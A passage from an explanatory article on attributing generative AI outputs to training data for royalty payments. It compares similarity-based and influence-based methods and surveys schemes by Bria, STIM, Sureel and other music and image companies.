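Music royalties can also be based on either resemblance or contribution. In *Computational Copyright*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) propose a system modelled on YouTube's Content ID, which finds copyrighted music in uploaded videos and passes revenue to its owners. Their system uses gradient-based methods to estimate how a generated piece would change if a training piece were missing. These estimates agreed reasonably well with the results of retraining.

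Deng and colleagues then compared the estimates with perceived similarity, which courts often rely on in infringement cases. The two measures agreed on the most influential pieces but showed poor agreement overall. The researchers conclude that similarity can catch the most obvious cases of memorisation but is not a suitable basis for royalties. *Large scale training data attribution* (2026) applies unlearning to a text-to-music model and examines how the resulting pattern of influence differs from the patterns found by similarity-based methods.

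Deng and colleagues showed in economic simulations that the rule for turning scores into payments strongly affects how unequal incomes are. In GMValuator, the platform's choice of $k$ has this effect. In the four-item example, the owner of $x_1$ receives two thirds of the money with $k=1$ but about a quarter with $k=3$, because a larger $k$ spreads the income more widely.

Similarity may be more useful for deciding which data to buy. *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets for maths problems, medical questions and physical reasoning, where each seller owned one training example. Three buyers, each with a small language model, valued the examples in one of four ways: at a constant rate, at random, by BM25 or by a gradient-based estimate of influence. The last two methods scored each example against 200 questions of the kind the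 buyer wanted its model to answer.

After buying up to 4,000 examples and training on them, buyers who used BM25 or influence generally had better models than other buyers. Those who used influence paid less per example than those who used BM25 or random values. Buyers who used a constant value paid the least, but their models were worse than those of buyers who used BM25 or influence. We can learn little about royalties from this comparison, because BM25 measured resemblance to a chosen task before training, not to what the finished model produced.

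Zhang and colleagues also argue that low prices eventually hurt buyers. In a simulation of 100 rounds, underpaid sellers left the market until little data remained for sale. This result follows largely from the researchers' assumption that a seller's chance of staying equals the price received divided by the fair price. Here the fair price is the one that maximises the seller's profit given what buyers are willing to pay, which is a different standard from the Shapley conditions.

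### Payment schemes in use

Companies disagree about whether detailed attribution is practical. Venable's *Attribution, Compensation, and Economics* (2026) reports that some consider it unrealistic, but calls for more transparent and granular payment systems. A study published by the European Parliament (2025) concludes that current models offer no reliable way to quantify or trace how training examples influence an output. Several companies nevertheless sell attribution or base payments on it.

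Bria, which trains image generators on licensed pictures, has a scheme close to the method in this reference. Bria's *Attribution Technology* describes a database with an embedding of every training image. For each output, the program searches for training images with similar composition, style, objects, texture, background and foreground. It then gives each of these images a relative weight, which adds less than 50 milliseconds to generation time. Bria calls these weights influence, but the procedure it describes measures resemblance. Identical outputs receive identical weights, which makes the results easy to check.

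Bria says that only works above a relevance threshold earn money. This could avoid one fault in GMValuator's formula, which pays the nearest items in full even when nothing in the training set is close to the output. Under Bria's scheme, distinctive works earn more, while contributors of common subjects share the revenue. Bria also promises that a growing catalogue will not dilute earnings, which is plausible if the new pictures show other subjects. But if Bria adds 3,000 lighthouse pictures and the revenue from lighthouse images stays the same, the photographer must earn less.

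The Swedish music royalty society STIM has a licence with separate payments for training and for generated music. STIM divides the training money equally among all the works in the licence. It intends to divide the money for generated music according to the works that influenced each output, but if the attribution is unreliable, it will instead use a rule based on how the works featured in the training data. STIM describes attribution as "relatively new and untested" and will initially evaluate it using monthly analyses from licensees. According to *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music*, the first licensee is the music generator Songfox, and the company Sureel provides the attribution.

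Sureel describes a "decoupled" option for its image service that encodes the training pictures with an AI model. The program then needs only the text prompt and the generated image to attribute an output, and it returns a percentage for each creator. This sounds more like comparing encodings than testing what happens when a creator's work is missing, although the method for music may differ.

Warner Music Group (2026) announced in June that it had agreed to buy Sureel. Its press release describes an "AI DNA" that breaks each work into parts and traces how models use them, but does not explain how Sureel measures that use. Making Scene's *AI Training Royalties Are Coming* reports that in July the distributor Symphonic announced a partnership that lets its artists opt in to licensed datasets that Sureel tracks.

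Other companies don't measure influence. According to Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works*, LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide divide revenue based on how much each contributor supplied to the dataset, while Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse promise to track influence within the model. Dividing revenue by quantity requires no similarity measure, but it pays for a work whether or not anyone generates anything like it, and it rewards padding a catalogue with copies.

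### The case for paying by resemblance

Similarity takes little compute to measure, and anyone with the outputs and the licensed works can repeat the calculation without access to the model. A contributor can also look at the matched pictures and judge whether the result makes sense, which is much harder to do with a gradient. If the contract specifies the similarity measure, the value of $k$ and the rules for duplicates, both sides can calculate the same payment.

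Similarity may also match what people care about. In *What does an attribution engine actually do?*, Corton distinguishes mathematical similarity, causal influence and the resemblance a listener notices, and wants attribution to use all three. An output can capture a singer's delivery so well that listeners recognise it, even if the song is unlike anything the singer has recorded. But Corton thinks simple embedding similarity distorts influence by rewarding quantity over quality, and can miss a famous riff in a different genre. She also argues that whoever runs the attribution should have no connection to an AI platform or a rights holder. Warner Music Group's purchase of Sureel conflicts with this, even though Warner says Sureel will remain a standalone platform.

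Whether resemblance is a fair basis for paying contributors depends on what the payment is for. If it is for lost sales, resemblance is relevant, because generated lighthouses that look like the photographer's pictures may compete with them. But the picture on her hard drive that was never used for training faces the same competition, so lost sales are no reason to pay only for pictures in the training set. If the payment is for helping to build the model, it makes sense to pay only for those pictures, but resemblance is a weak measure of how much each one helped.

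Parties can agree to pay for resemblance without resolving this. Musicologize complains that reports on these schemes do not address whether copyright protects what the scores measure. For example, nobody owns the idea of a white lighthouse at dusk, but a contributor may be paid for it under a similarity score. Deng and colleagues explain that US infringement cases usually require evidence of access to the original as well as similarity. A similarity score can at best help establish similarity.

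Liu and colleagues advise anyone who uses attribution scores to allocate payments or assess infringement to also consider independent evidence and context. For the photographer, that evidence could include the developer's record of which of her pictures it used, the terms of her licence, or a test of the model without any of her portfolio.
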